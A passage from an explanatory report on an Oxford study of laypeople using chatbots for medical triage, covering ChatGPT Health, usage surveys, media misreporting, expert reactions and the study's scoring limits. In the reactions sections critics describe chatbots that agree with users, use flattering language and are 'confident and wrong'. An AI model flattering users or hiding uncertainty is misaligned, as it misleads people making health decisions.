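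Researchers outside the companies have had to ask users for their chat histories. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for theirs, and collected 202,590 conversations. Health accounted for 5.4% of conversations in Pakistan, 6.7% in Nigeria, 7.1% in India and 11.6% in Brazil. The participants came from a crowdwork website and do not represent their countries, and these are shares of conversations, while OpenAI's "over 5%" is a share of messages. Still, the results make OpenAI's figure look plausible. Questions about symptoms, conditions and care made up roughly a third of the health conversations, compared with about a fifth on Copilot.

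A different definition gives a much larger number. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an analysis of privacy risks in ChatGPT logs, found explicit personal health information in 21% of conversations. About two thirds of these disclosures were low-risk details such as lifestyle tracking, and only 16%, or 3.4% of all conversations, concerned acute symptoms such as pain or a rash.

### What independent surveys add

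Surveys can cover people who use any chatbot, and their reasons for using it. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults between 24 February and 2 March and found that 32% had used AI tools in the past year for information or advice about their physical or mental health. Far more had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%), although search engines now often display AI summaries.

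Among people who had used AI for health, 65% said a major reason was wanting quick information or support, and 41% said a major reason was looking something up before deciding whether to see a provider. With 458 users in the sample, the margin of error on both figures is 6 percentage points. That 41% is about 13% of all adults.

KFF also asked more directly about using AI for advice on a decision, which is not quite the same as looking something up beforehand. On physical health, 16% of all adults said they had used AI in the past year for help deciding whether to see a doctor or seek care. That is more than half of the 29% who had used it for physical health at all. Triage is thus a common use among Americans who consult AI about their physical health, even if it takes up a small share of conversations. Both can be true because KFF counts anyone who asked even once in the year.

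Use is also growing. In a second poll, in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. In an Australian survey that covered only ChatGPT, one in ten people had asked it a health question in the first half of 2024 (InSight+, 2025). Of these, 61% had asked at least one question that would usually need clinical advice.

OpenAI reported a much higher figure than KFF, saying that three in five US adults had used AI for health or healthcare in just the past three months. Axios described the company's research as a survey of ChatGPT users, run with an AI-powered tool called Knit. If the figure comes from that survey, it describes people who already use a chatbot, which would explain much of the gap. KFF drew its sample to represent all US adults, so its 32% is the better national estimate.

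Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reported that 55% of the AI users in OpenAI's survey had checked or explored symptoms. That figure includes anyone who recalled doing so at least once in three months, with any AI tool. Gizmodo attributed the result to ChatGPT user data and wrote that more than half of users ask the chatbot about symptoms, which OpenAI's message counts do not show.

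None of these figures measures how many people act on a chatbot's triage advice. To find out, researchers would need to know what the chatbot recommended, what the person then did, and what a doctor would have advised. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that they could see people's questions but not what happened afterwards, including whether anyone sought care.

In KFF's survey, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. KFF did not ask what the AI had recommended, so some of the 58% may have gone against its advice, and many of the others may have had a minor complaint that needed no doctor. Of all adults under 30, 21% had consulted AI about their physical health and not followed up with a provider, about twice the share among older adults.

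The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) quotes Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week. She regularly uses ChatGPT and Copilot to decide whether to take time off for an appointment or just monitor the problem. The Star also concluded from the polls that AI has not stopped people from seeking professional care, because 80% of adults consult professionals and only about 30% use AI. That comparison is too weak to support the conclusion, since someone who saw a doctor in March and skipped a needed visit in June on a chatbot's advice would be in both groups.

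### First reactions

The people who welcomed ChatGPT Health mostly spoke from their own experience. Axios quoted Yana Welinder, head of AI at the software company Amplitude, who had been using ChatGPT "constantly" for family health questions and wanted a separate place for them. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (Goldman, 2026) recounted a story that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters. Simo was in hospital with an infection after a kidney stone, and a junior doctor had prescribed a standard antibiotic. ChatGPT, which had Simo's medical history, warned that the drug could reactivate a dangerous earlier infection, and the doctor was relieved to be told.

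In that case the chatbot checked a prescription against a record, and a doctor was there to judge the warning. OpenAI's January report includes a case closer to triage. Ayrin Santoso, in San Francisco, said that her mother in Indonesia had suddenly lost vision and that the family had put it down to tiredness. ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke, and her mother went to hospital. The advice was good, but OpenAI chose the story, and successes selected by a company can't show how often its chatbot gets such cases wrong.

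In the United States, much of the criticism concerned privacy. HIPAA, the federal law that protects medical records, applies to healthcare providers and insurers but not to a company like OpenAI. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) that people who share their records with the chatbot lose that protection. OpenAI is then bound only by its own promises, which it can change. Axios added that a court could order the company to hand over health conversations. OpenAI stores health data separately from a user's other chats, but this doesn't keep the data from OpenAI or the courts.

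Other critics doubted the advice itself. The writer Aidan Moher asked what would happen when "a hypochondriac with a headache" consults a model that tends to agree with its users. Anil Dash, a technologist who campaigns for more humane technology, also thought giving medical information to a chatbot was a bad idea. But Dash called ChatGPT easier to understand than most medical jargon, far more accessible than the care most people can afford, and "very often pretty accurate in broad strokes".

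Australian GPs were also divided, Liotta (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health*, an article for their professional college's news site. Michael Wright, the college's president, saw the product as the successor to "Dr Google" and thought GPs could use it with patients in consultations, provided they checked that its information suited the person. David Adam, a member of the college's technology committee, said "you cannot take the people behind ChatGPT at their word". He expected some patients to arrive well informed and others confused by flattering language with no basis in reality.

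Goldman described a race to become the AI "front door" for consumer healthcare, a phrase Bean and colleagues had also picked up in Britain. The law firm Epstein Becker Green noted that Anthropic followed on 11 January with Claude for Healthcare, which can also connect to medical records. Google had announced no comparable feature for its chatbot, Gemini. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *ChatGPT's AI Health-Care Push Has a Fatal Flaw*, suggested that Google may have held back because it knew from experience how badly such projects can go.

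On 21 January ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, named the use of AI chatbots in medicine the most significant health technology hazard of 2026. Science News reported that the warning covered use by clinicians as well as patients. A week later, researchers pointed out in The Conversation's *ChatGPT wants to be your doctor now* (2026) that most of what anyone knew about ChatGPT Health came from the company that launched it.

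## February 2026: the authors' warnings, the chief medical officer and the headlines

On Monday 9 February, the day the paper appeared, four of its authors published a press release through the Oxford Internet Institute, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026). Its language was harsher than the paper's. Reporters took much of their wording from the release, so some comments on the study reached readers as findings.

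### The authors' statements

Rebecca Payne, the study's clinical lead, said that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". She also warned patients that "asking a large language model about their symptoms can be dangerous", because the model may name the wrong illness or miss an emergency. Payne had taken the same view in July 2025, when she told Blackburn that AI could have a role in healthcare "but not as a physician". Blackburn's article opens with a warning that chatbots "cannot replace a doctor", but that phrase is Blackburn's, not the researchers'.

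The study shows that a chatbot can give a dangerous answer, but not that asking one is more dangerous than searching the web. About two thirds of the conditions that the models mentioned were not on the doctors' lists, and GPT-4o advised one participant with the signs of a brain haemorrhage to rest in a dark room. But the control group also tended to choose a less urgent course of action than the doctors had, and chatbot users did not differ significantly from that group. The study had no group that consulted a doctor, so Payne's comparison with a physician is a GP's judgement, not something the researchers measured.

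Adam Mahdi called the gap between benchmark scores and performance with people a "wake-up call" for developers and regulators, and said AI systems need testing with diverse, real users "just as we require clinical trials for new medications". He connected this with his group's earlier conclusion that many AI evaluations lack construct validity, meaning that they don't measure what their designers say they measure.

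The comparison with medicines is good up to a point. A model that can answer exam questions may still fail to help people who don't know what to tell it, just as a drug that kills bacteria in a dish may fail to help patients. But a drug stays the same after its trial, whereas companies frequently replace their models, so a regulator would have to decide which changes call for a new trial. The press release also recommends testing "in the real world" before deployment, which goes beyond the invented scenarios that Bean and colleagues used.

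Andrew Bean made the mildest of the three statements. He said good testing is the key to understanding how to use the technology, and that he hoped the study would help people develop safer and more useful systems. He had given Blackburn the same statement seven months earlier.

Bean and colleagues sometimes overstated their results. They described chatbots as "less helpful than search engines" under the headline of the release, and wrote on the project's web page that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". The control group did significantly better at naming conditions, but the study found no significant difference in choosing the right level of care. It also didn't test people's judgement alone, because the control group could use searches and the NHS website as well as what they already knew. The release also included a warning about risks to people asking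 about "their own medical symptoms", although every participant was asking about an invented patient.

### How the story spread

Springer Nature, which publishes the journal, issued a more cautious release, saying that LLMs "may not" help the public make better decisions. Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026) kept the "may not" in its headline. Scimex, a website that carries science releases for journalists, used a more definite headline, *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. The publisher also misnamed the lead author as Adam Bean and said that each participant received ten scenarios, when nobody received more than two.

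The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* repeated most of the institute's release on 10 February. The university wrote on its medical sciences division's website that chatbots can provide "potentially dangerous advice", so the idea of danger came from Oxford before any journalist put it more strongly.

Outlets in Africa and Asia ran a story from the news agency AFP with few changes. Citizen Digital in Kenya published it on 9 February as *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026), and eNCA in South Africa and Free Malaysia Today used the same headline. Daily Sabah in Turkey used a milder one, *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*. Its version describes the traditional sources as "human-reviewed", which is not true of everything a web search turns up.

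AFP also sought comment from David Shaw, a bioethicist at Maastricht University who was not involved in the study. He considered it very important because it highlighted real medical risks, and advised people to trust only reliable sources such as the NHS. His advice fits the results fairly well, since people in the control group went directly to the NHS website more often than to any other. But the researchers compared whole groups, so their main result cannot show how much of the control group's advantage came from that website.

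Reuters gave a fuller account, which The Express Tribune in Pakistan published as *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026). Mahdi told the agency that there was a "huge gap" between the potential of AI and what happened when people used it. His team planned similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time.

The New York Times published *Health Advice From A.I. Chatbots Is Frequently Wrong, Study Shows* (2026) on 9 February, and The Star in Malaysia reprinted it a month later. 404 Media published *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* on the same day as the study. Its headline closely resembles a line on the researchers' own web page, "chatbots still make terrible doctors". In Germany, heise online asked in its headline whether ChatGPT could replace a doctor. The Australian trade magazine mivision (2026) quoted Mahdi's comparison with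 clinical trials.

The BBC's headline was "Using AI for medical advice 'dangerous', study finds". In a message titled *BBC* to members of the health information network HIFA, Pakenham-Walsh (2026) quoted the headline and parts of the article and compared them with the paper.

Chatbot users did no better than the control group, but that result means little to readers who don't know what the control group did. The table shows how six outlets described the control group.

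| Outlet | Headline | The control group's sources |
|---|---|---|
| Scimex | Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots | Any other resource, such as an internet search |
| AFP, in Citizen Digital | AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds | Internet search engines |
| Reuters, in The Express Tribune | Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients seeking medical advice | An internet search, their experience or the NHS website |
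| BBC, quoted by Pakenham-Walsh | Using AI for medical advice 'dangerous', study finds | Traditional methods "such as seeing a GP" |
| New York Times, in The Star | Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows | Any method they would use at home, "mainly Googling" |
| Science News | Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots | Mostly Google or other search engines |

The BBC's description of the control group is wrong. People in that group used whatever they would normally use at home, and they could hardly have seen a GP about an invented illness. The mistake changes what the result means. If the control group had seen GPs, "no better" could mean that a chatbot is as good as a family doctor. It would also mean that GPs miss the problem in more than half of common cases, since the control group named a relevant condition only about 47% of the time.

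The BBC may have misread the press release, which gives "seeing a GP" as an example of what participants could choose to do. IT News Africa's *Is it Dangerous to Use AI for Medical Advice?* (2026) and iAfrica made the same mistake in very similar words.

### "Dangerous", "bad advice" and "no better than Google"

Pakenham-Walsh searched the paper for "danger" and "dangerous", found neither, and called the findings "a little more nuanced" than the BBC's report. The BBC had put the word in quotation marks but attributed it to the study, although it came from Payne's statement in the press release. The BBC's article said that seeking advice from a chatbot "can be" dangerous, but the headline left out "can be".

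AFP's phrase "bad health advice" is harder to check, because the researchers mainly scored the participants' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations, but many participants left it out of their answers, so some wrong answers followed good suggestions. AFP is more accurate in the story's second sentence than in the headline, writing that chatbots do not give people *better* advice than they can find by traditional methods.

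The New York Times' phrase "frequently wrong" has firmer support, since only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were on the doctors' lists. The researchers counted a suggestion as wrong only if none of the four doctors had listed it, so they had already allowed for a range of reasonable possibilities, including some that would turn out not to be the cause.

In the same story, the New York Times said that chatbots were "no better than Google" at guiding people to a diagnosis or a next step. That is a fair summary of the results on next steps, but chatbot users did worse than the control group on diagnosis. The paper's abstract also describes both results as "no better", so a reporter who relied on it would have missed the difference. Science News did report the gap in diagnosis, with success rates of more than 40% for people who searched and about 35% for those who used chatbots, and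 Mahdi confirmed to the magazine that the difference was statistically meaningful.

The New York Times story was better than most in reporting that the models struggled to judge urgency even when the researchers gave them the full scenario. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients interact with AI at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, suggested that models learn mainly from textbooks and case reports and get little of the practice doctors get in making open-ended decisions. Her explanation, which the Oxford study did not test, would account for why the models named the right illness far more reliably than they chose the right place to go for care. Ethan Goh, who led the earlier trial of GPT-4 with American doctors, cautioned that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up case.

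The story's least reliable claim is that "user error" appeared to cause the mistakes about half the time. It seems to come from the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, in 16 of which the first message left out something important. That is a share of conversations rather than mistakes, and Bean and colleagues did not report how many of the 16 ended in a wrong answer. Reuters and Springer Nature mentioned the 30 conversations, but The New York Times did not, so its readers could easily have assumed that the researchers had analysed the mistakes of all 1,298 participants.

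Springer Nature introduced a different error when it wrote that participants often gave the models "incomplete or incorrect" information, and Reuters followed with "incomplete or wrong". In the journal, Bean and colleagues describe users leaving out information, but not giving incorrect information. The Science News subheading attributed the poor results to "how volunteers prompted them". Poor prompts can't explain why so many people failed to use the chatbot's correct suggestions.

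Reuters also simplified the two headache descriptions. It reported that both participants described the same symptoms, but that one called the headache the "worst ever" and the other "terrible". Readers would conclude that the chatbot had changed its advice because of an adjective, but only one of the participants had said that the headache came on suddenly.

ConsumerAffairs' *'Dr. AI' may not be the most reliable source of medical advice* said the Oxford researchers found that chatbots can misinterpret medical guidelines even when they cite credible sources. That may well happen, but Bean and colleagues did not test for it.

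### A statistician and the medical journals

Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, noticed the missing detail about the headache. In *Medical chatbots*, a post on the blog Stats Chat on 10 February, Lumley (2026) asked whether the fault lay with the questions or the answers. Lumley argued that learning what to ask someone who is not a specialist is an important part of a doctor's training, as it is for statisticians, lawyers and plumbers. A chatbot that had not received all the information could therefore still be at fault, though blaming it might seem unfair. On this view, what the New York Times called "user error" can also be a chatbot's failure to ask a question, as when the first headache patient left out the sudden onset.

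Lumley saw no barrier in principle to software that takes a good medical history, and concluded only that chatbots "aren't there yet". Treating the conversations as history-taking is more useful than dividing their mistakes into human and machine ones, because a company can change what its chatbot asks much more easily than it can train the public. Lumley was less exact about the main result, describing the chatbots as no worse than "unaided lay people". The control group could use the whole internet, and did better than the chatbot users at naming conditions.

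The GP Helen Salisbury made a similar argument in *AI medical chatbots*, a column for *The BMJ* (Salisbury, 2026). Doctors know that a drug can work *in vitro*, in a test tube, and fail *in vivo*, in a living patient. Salisbury proposed adding *in silico*, for results that hold only inside a computer. Patients do not give all their relevant symptoms in the first sentence, and they include distracting details because they cannot know what matters. Sorting through these takes clinical reasoning, which Salisbury believes LLMs lack.

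Salisbury objected to the paper's phrase "why humans fail when interacting with LLM-based tools", and asked whether it is really the humans who are failing. The objection is fair to that sentence, which goes on to suggest aversion to technology and bias against algorithms as possible reasons. But elsewhere in the paper, Bean and colleagues took much the same position as Salisbury. They wrote that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important, and that chatbots for patients will need similar skills.

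Salisbury also misread two of the results. Salisbury gave 43% as the rate of correct advice about what to do next and called it alarmingly low, but 43% is the share of correct choices made by all the participants, including the control group, which had no chatbot advice. Salisbury also wrote that the chatbots tended to underestimate how serious the symptoms were. The researchers reported this about the participants, again including those without a chatbot. It is a real problem that laypeople tend to underestimate urgency, but this study gives no evidence that chatbots cause it.

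A March 2026 editorial in *eClinicalMedicine*, a Lancet group journal, covered the study's subject more broadly. The editors wrote that chatbots often give misleading or dangerous information despite doing well in exams. They called for publicity campaigns and disclaimers until better tools and regulation arrive. Their most specific evidence came from a separate safety test of ChatGPT Health, which assessed the product's answers but not what people did with them.

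Disclaimers seem unlikely to solve the problems that the Oxford group saw. A general warning does not help a worried person decide which of a chatbot's two or three suggestions to take seriously. GPT-4o had already told the first headache patient to consult a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse, but someone with a brain haemorrhage needs help without waiting.

Lin's post on the blog of the journal *American Family Physician*, *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, was also critical. But Lin accepted that chatbots can help in several low-stakes situations, using a list from a patient handout that includes translating medical jargon and brainstorming possible causes. The second use is hard to reconcile with the Oxford results, because naming possible causes was the task on which chatbot users did worse than the control group.

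### Chris Whitty's remarks

Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, criticised chatbots in front of medical journalists in early March. *GPs forced to ‘undo’ incorrect AI information patients read*, in Pulse, a magazine for GPs, said he spoke at a Medical Journalists' Association event "last week". This was almost certainly his annual lecture to the association, which took place on 5 March. Pharmacy Business' *Chris Whitty warns against relying too much on weight loss drugs* also covered the lecture, but led with obesity.

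Whitty was answering a general question about people who use LLMs such as ChatGPT to explain their symptoms. The answer Pulse quoted does not refer to the Oxford study, so it is better treated as a senior doctor's separate opinion than as an official response to the research.

Whitty's main complaint was that most models are "remarkably bad" at indicating when an answer is uncertain. He would have liked them to give the chance that an answer was right, such as 10%. He said doctors and government advisers tell the public how uncertain their advice is, whereas the models are "often both confident and wrong". A GP with a short appointment then has to correct the wrong information before dealing with the patient's problem. Whitty thought the models were weakest for people with several illnesses at once, people with a rare disease, and people from ethnic groups with different patterns of disease.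 He expected the models to "get a lot better", but said that for now nobody knows which of their answers are accurate.

The Oxford study offers little evidence on most of this. Its scenarios covered ten common conditions, and the researchers did not report how certain the models sounded. The closest overlap is its finding that participants could hardly tell the models' good suggestions from the poor ones. One participant trusted the chatbot because it "seemed pretty confident", which is what worried Whitty, but this is a single remark from 1,800 conversations.

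GPs also have to correct wrong ideas that don't come from chatbots. More than half of the control group's answers named no relevant condition, so many of those people would also have arrived at the surgery with the wrong illness in mind. Chatbots could still make a GP's job harder if patients hold on more firmly to a chatbot's confident answer than to something they found in a search. Neither Whitty's remarks nor the Oxford experiment settles whether patients do this.

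### Payne's comparison with secretaries

Payne discussed both the study and the warning from Whitty, the chief medical officer, in an article for The Conversation. The news aggregator QOSHE dates the article to 31 March, and the vaccine alliance Gavi republished it as *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*. Payne mentioned Whitty's warning in the second paragraph and introduced the study in the next sentence, so a reader could easily have thought that Whitty was talking about the study.

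Payne's article is more careful than the February press release. She separated the two results, writing that chatbot users were less likely than the control group to identify the right condition and no better at choosing where to seek care. She wrote that the models did not lack medical knowledge, and blamed miscommunication between users and chatbots.

Payne described the Calgary–Cambridge model, which is used to teach medical students how to run a consultation, to explain why knowledge is not enough. The doctor builds a rapport, asks careful questions, finds out what the patient fears and expects, explains the findings, and agrees a plan. In the Oxford conversations, the chatbots most obviously fell short at asking questions and explaining which of several possibilities mattered most.

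Payne concluded that today's chatbots work "more like secretaries than physicians". They are good at organising information and summarising text, so they can help draft clinical notes, condense patients' records and write referral letters. She did not think they should be patients' first point of contact with healthcare. The Oxford study supports her caution about that role, at least for the three models it tested. It did not test secretarial tasks, and a mistake in a clinical note could also harm a patient.

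Payne also answered a common objection to such research, that companies have often updated their models by the time a journal publishes the results. She wrote that studies of triage with newer versions "suggest the same problems remain". By the logic of her own experiment, though, researchers would have to test newer models with human participants again, not just on their own, to learn whether people now make better decisions with their help.

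## OpenAI's reply and the dispute over what the study shows

An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the models now behind ChatGPT were significantly better at answering health questions than GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in the Oxford study, which the company had since phased out. According to the reprint in The Star, the spokesperson cited internal data in which many newer models were far less likely to make common mistakes, including invented facts and errors in potentially urgent situations. Current models were also roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Meta, which made Llama 3, did not respond to the Times.

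A month later the company gave NPR, the American public broadcaster, a similar answer. OpenAI argued that the researchers had used an older version and that the company had since dealt with some of the problems they found (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*).

Doctors who study AI raised other objections, mostly in interviews, about the invented patients and about what a chatbot should be compared with. The journal attached only one formal notice to the paper, an April correction by Bean and colleagues that fixed the labels on two charts.

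### The age of the models

GPT-4o was three months old when the Oxford group began recruiting in August 2024, and 21 months old when the paper came out. More than nine of those months passed after the journal received the manuscript.

That is an ordinary delay for this kind of research. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) mapped 11,628 medical papers on LLMs and found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, who wrote it, think trials lag behind other research mainly because researchers choose older models. Of the trials that named a model, 62% tested a family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. That explanation doesn't fit the Oxford group, which chose a nearly new model that aged during analysis and peer review.

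The study still describes the help that people could get from GPT-4o in the autumn of 2024, when many were asking it about their health. The objection that it may not describe the help people get now is stronger for OpenAI's model than for Meta's. OpenAI can withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but Llama 3 has open weights, so anyone with a copy can keep running it. Bean and colleagues included Llama 3 because they thought developers were most likely to build specialised medical models on it.

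OpenAI's figures are hard to assess. The Star does not report how many conversations the company examined, which models it compared or how often GPT-4o had asked a question. Asking six times as often would mean asking in 30% of conversations if the old rate was 5%, but in 90% if it was 15%. Counting questions also doesn't show whether they were the right ones. For the student with the sudden headache, the useful question was how the pain had begun, and a chatbot that asked about sleep or stress would have raised the count without helping.

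The Oxford researchers replied that medical knowledge had not been the main problem. "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it," Adam Mahdi told Science News. In *AI in primary care*, an article for the GP magazine BJGP Life, Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026) blamed a failure of communication between humans and machines rather than the AI itself. On this view, a model that knows more medicine would have the same problem. They called claims that LLMs are ready to advise patients unsupervised "premature".

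This reply is strong on identifying medical conditions. Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, so more medical knowledge could hardly have improved their users' answers. The reply is weaker on where to seek care, because the models alone chose correctly only 56.3% of the time. A newer model that judged urgency better could give people better advice even if they talked to it in the same way.

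The reply also does not address follow-up questions, which are part of communicating and which Andrew Bean had said chatbots should ask. In the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, nine users started with incomplete information and never supplied the rest. Better questions might have helped them, but would probably have been less help to the many participants who saw a relevant condition on the screen and then left it out of their answer. To help those participants, a chatbot would have to make fewer suggestions or explain clearly which ones matter most. *SymptomAI* (2026), a study with 13,917 users of the Fitbit app, was designed to test the value of questions directly by randomly assigning people either to chatbots with different instructions for asking them or to a conversation that the user led.

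Rebecca Payne had also pointed to triage studies of newer models, but the article that Gavi republished does not name them. The best-known study of this kind at the time was the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health. Because the researchers gave the chatbot written scenarios themselves, the test could show that a current product misjudges urgency but not that people still struggle to communicate with it. OpenAI objected to that test too, telling Pulse that it did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. At the end of March 2026, neither team had tested a current product with real users, since the participants in the Oxford study had used an old model.

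Much of the disagreement is about how broadly to state the conclusion. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that evaluate LLMs and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, although each paper tests particular models. They cite the Oxford trial as an example of a study whose researchers registered their plans and identified the models, and say the problem arises later, when other people cite such work. They also warn that a result is not false just because the model tested was behind the best available one.

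That is a fair account of the Oxford abstract, which lists all three models. But some of the broad claims came from the authors. They wrote that "current generations of LLMs" do not appear to improve people's understanding of medical information, and by February 2026 the three models were no longer current. The University of Oxford then announced that "AI just isn't ready" to take on a physician's role. The experiment instead supports the article's narrower claim that none of the tested models was ready for direct patient care.

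### Participants who were not ill

Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford University that evaluates medical AI, had warned that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up case.

Researchers in this field usually rely on such cases. The review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* found four studies of how well LLMs judge where someone should seek care. None let patients enter their own symptoms, and three used fictitious cases. Goh's own trial with American doctors also used written cases.

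Researchers use invented cases partly for safety and partly because an invented case comes with an agreed answer. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study that followed people who had used symptom-checking apps about real complaints. The apps seemed to make some of them feel less urgency, but the researchers could not find out afterwards whether those people had decided correctly.

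Role-play could have distorted the Oxford results. The participants were not in pain, and they received the same £2.25 whether their answers were right or wrong. Someone with a frightening headache might write a longer message, press the chatbot for a clear answer or ask a second time, or might be too ill to type more than a few words. Fear could push people towards the emergency department, while a long wait, a lost day's pay or a large bill could keep them at home. Participants in every group tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had, and some of that may be because a wrong answer had no consequences for them.

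All of this also applies to the control group, whose members had the same pay and invented symptoms and might have searched more carefully if they had really been ill. The comparison between the groups is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage. Participants chose the right level of care 43% of the time, but that figure is weak evidence of how often real patients do.

However, low motivation may have lowered the chatbot users' scores more than the control group's. Describing an illness to a chatbot takes some effort, and a person paid a flat fee may stop after one short message. Someone in the control group who thought they recognised hay fever could answer without looking anything up.

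Follow-up questions create another imbalance. Suppose a chatbot asks whether the pain gets worse when the user presses below the right ribs. A real patient can press and find out, but a participant has to guess or say they don't know if the scenario does not mention it. The control group had a milder form of the same problem, since they could read a list of warning signs but could not check their own bodies for them. An experiment with invented patients is therefore likely to underestimate a chatbot that asks a lot of good questions. This hardly affected the Oxford results, because the models in that study rarely asked any, but it would matter in a repeat with the newer models that OpenAI describes.

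The scenarios helped the chatbot users by describing the symptoms in plain words. A real patient has to notice and describe symptoms alone, and may not realise that a swollen calf has anything to do with being short of breath.

Kopka and colleagues had addressed part of Goh's objection before the Oxford study came out. In March 2024 they recruited 600 people in Germany without professional medical training and gave each of them one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and looking after the problem themselves. They then read advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. Each participant earned €0.53, plus €0.06 if the final choice was right.

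ChatGPT's advice made no difference to its readers' accuracy. They chose correctly 54.8% of the time before seeing it and 54.2% afterwards. Among those who read Ada's advice, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%.

So a chatbot failed to improve people's decisions even when the cases came from real patients and a correct answer earned a small bonus. Good advice from Ada did improve decisions, even though those participants were also recruited through the website Prolific and judged someone else's symptoms for very little money. That makes it harder to blame the Oxford result on bored participants alone.

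Unlike the Oxford participants, the German participants read a finished answer instead of talking to either system. The researchers had obtained the answer by giving ChatGPT the whole description or entering the symptoms into Ada, so the participants did not have to decide what to tell the chatbot, a task at which many of the Oxford participants had failed. Like the Oxford participants, they were not ill. Settling Goh's objection would require a trial in which people ask about their own symptoms and doctors judge what each of them should have done.

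### How the answers were scored

The scoring received less attention in public, but it affects how much weight each of the study's figures can bear.

Participants named conditions in their own words, and a program accepted an answer if its spelling differed by no more than 20% from a condition on the doctors' list. A program like this can reject a sensible answer in everyday language, such as "bleed on the brain", if the list contains only the clinical name, even though the person who wrote it understood the danger.

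The researchers checked the program against 200 hand-scored answers and found that it wrongly rejected only 1%. They had used the same answers to choose the 20% threshold, so the program may have been slightly less accurate on the rest. But the control group led the chatbot users by at least 12 percentage points, and spelling could explain a gap that large only if the program had wrongly rejected far more of the chatbot users' answers. Chatbot users could copy a condition's name from the screen, so it isn't obvious why that would have happened.

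The scoring is a bigger problem for the contrast between models and people. It did not penalize wrong conditions, and a model asked for all the relevant ones can easily produce a long list, which gives it several chances to be right. The participants usually named only one or two. Some of the drop from 94.9% to about a third may therefore come from the models listing more conditions than the participants did.

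The question may have encouraged short answers. It asked for conditions as reasons for choosing a particular service, and the researchers gave a single condition, "suspected broken bone", as an example. A participant who chose an ambulance because of a possible brain haemorrhage might reasonably see no need to add meningitis, but leaving it out would lower the chance of matching the list.

The five options for care were specific to Britain. Participants saw a description of each one, and many already knew the system, but a chatbot has no information about the user's country unless the user provides it. Some advice may have been medically sound but hard to use when choosing between an urgent GP appointment and the accident and emergency department. A trial in a country with different services could produce different percentages.

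Requiring an exact match also makes near misses look as bad as serious errors. Bean and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing how urgent each group's choices were, and found no significant difference.

The result for GPT-4o was close to significant, though. If the model had no effect on urgency, chance alone would produce a shift at least as large as the observed one about 2% of the time (p = 0.023). Researchers who test one model normally accept anything below 5% as significant, but a standard correction for testing three models lowers the limit to about 1.7%, which the result narrowly missed. The shift was towards more urgent care, which would have been an improvement on average because people in every group tended to choose care that was not urgent enough. A supporter of chatbots could reasonably treat this as a hint of a benefit worth testing in a larger trial. But GPT-4o's users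 matched the doctors' choice no more often than the control group did, so the shift isn't evidence that the model helped people choose correctly.

Kopka and colleagues offer a rough check on whether five options were too many. They used only three, combining the emergency department and the ambulance into one, but their participants chose correctly only a little over half the time before receiving any advice. Laypeople seem to find the decision difficult even with broad options.

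#### The models' own 56.3%

Someone who copied GPT-4o's choice of care every time would have been wrong in about a third of cases, so the study could not have found a very large benefit from using chatbots for this, however well people and chatbots had communicated. The authors' explanation, that communication failed, fits the results for naming conditions much better than those for choosing care.

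In BMJ Future Health (2026), the GP Helen Salisbury argued that judging risk matters too, and that the problem is not mostly about reaching a diagnosis. If Danielle Bitterman is right that models get little practice in making open-ended decisions, feeding a model more medical literature would do little to improve how it judges urgency, and developers would need to train it on how doctors actually make decisions. OpenAI's claim that its newer models make fewer errors in urgent situations is therefore the most important part of its reply here, and the part most in need of checking by outsiders.

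The low figure might also partly reflect the answer key. The three doctors who wrote the scenarios also decided the right level of care. Four independent doctors listed the possible conditions, but the article does not describe them choosing the level of care, so it is unclear how often a GP new to the scenarios would have picked the same service. A score of 56.3% would be poor if independent doctors agreed with the key 95% of the time, but much closer to that of a competent professional if they agreed 70% of the time. This uncertainty applies equally to people with and without a chatbot, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them.

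#### Ten illnesses

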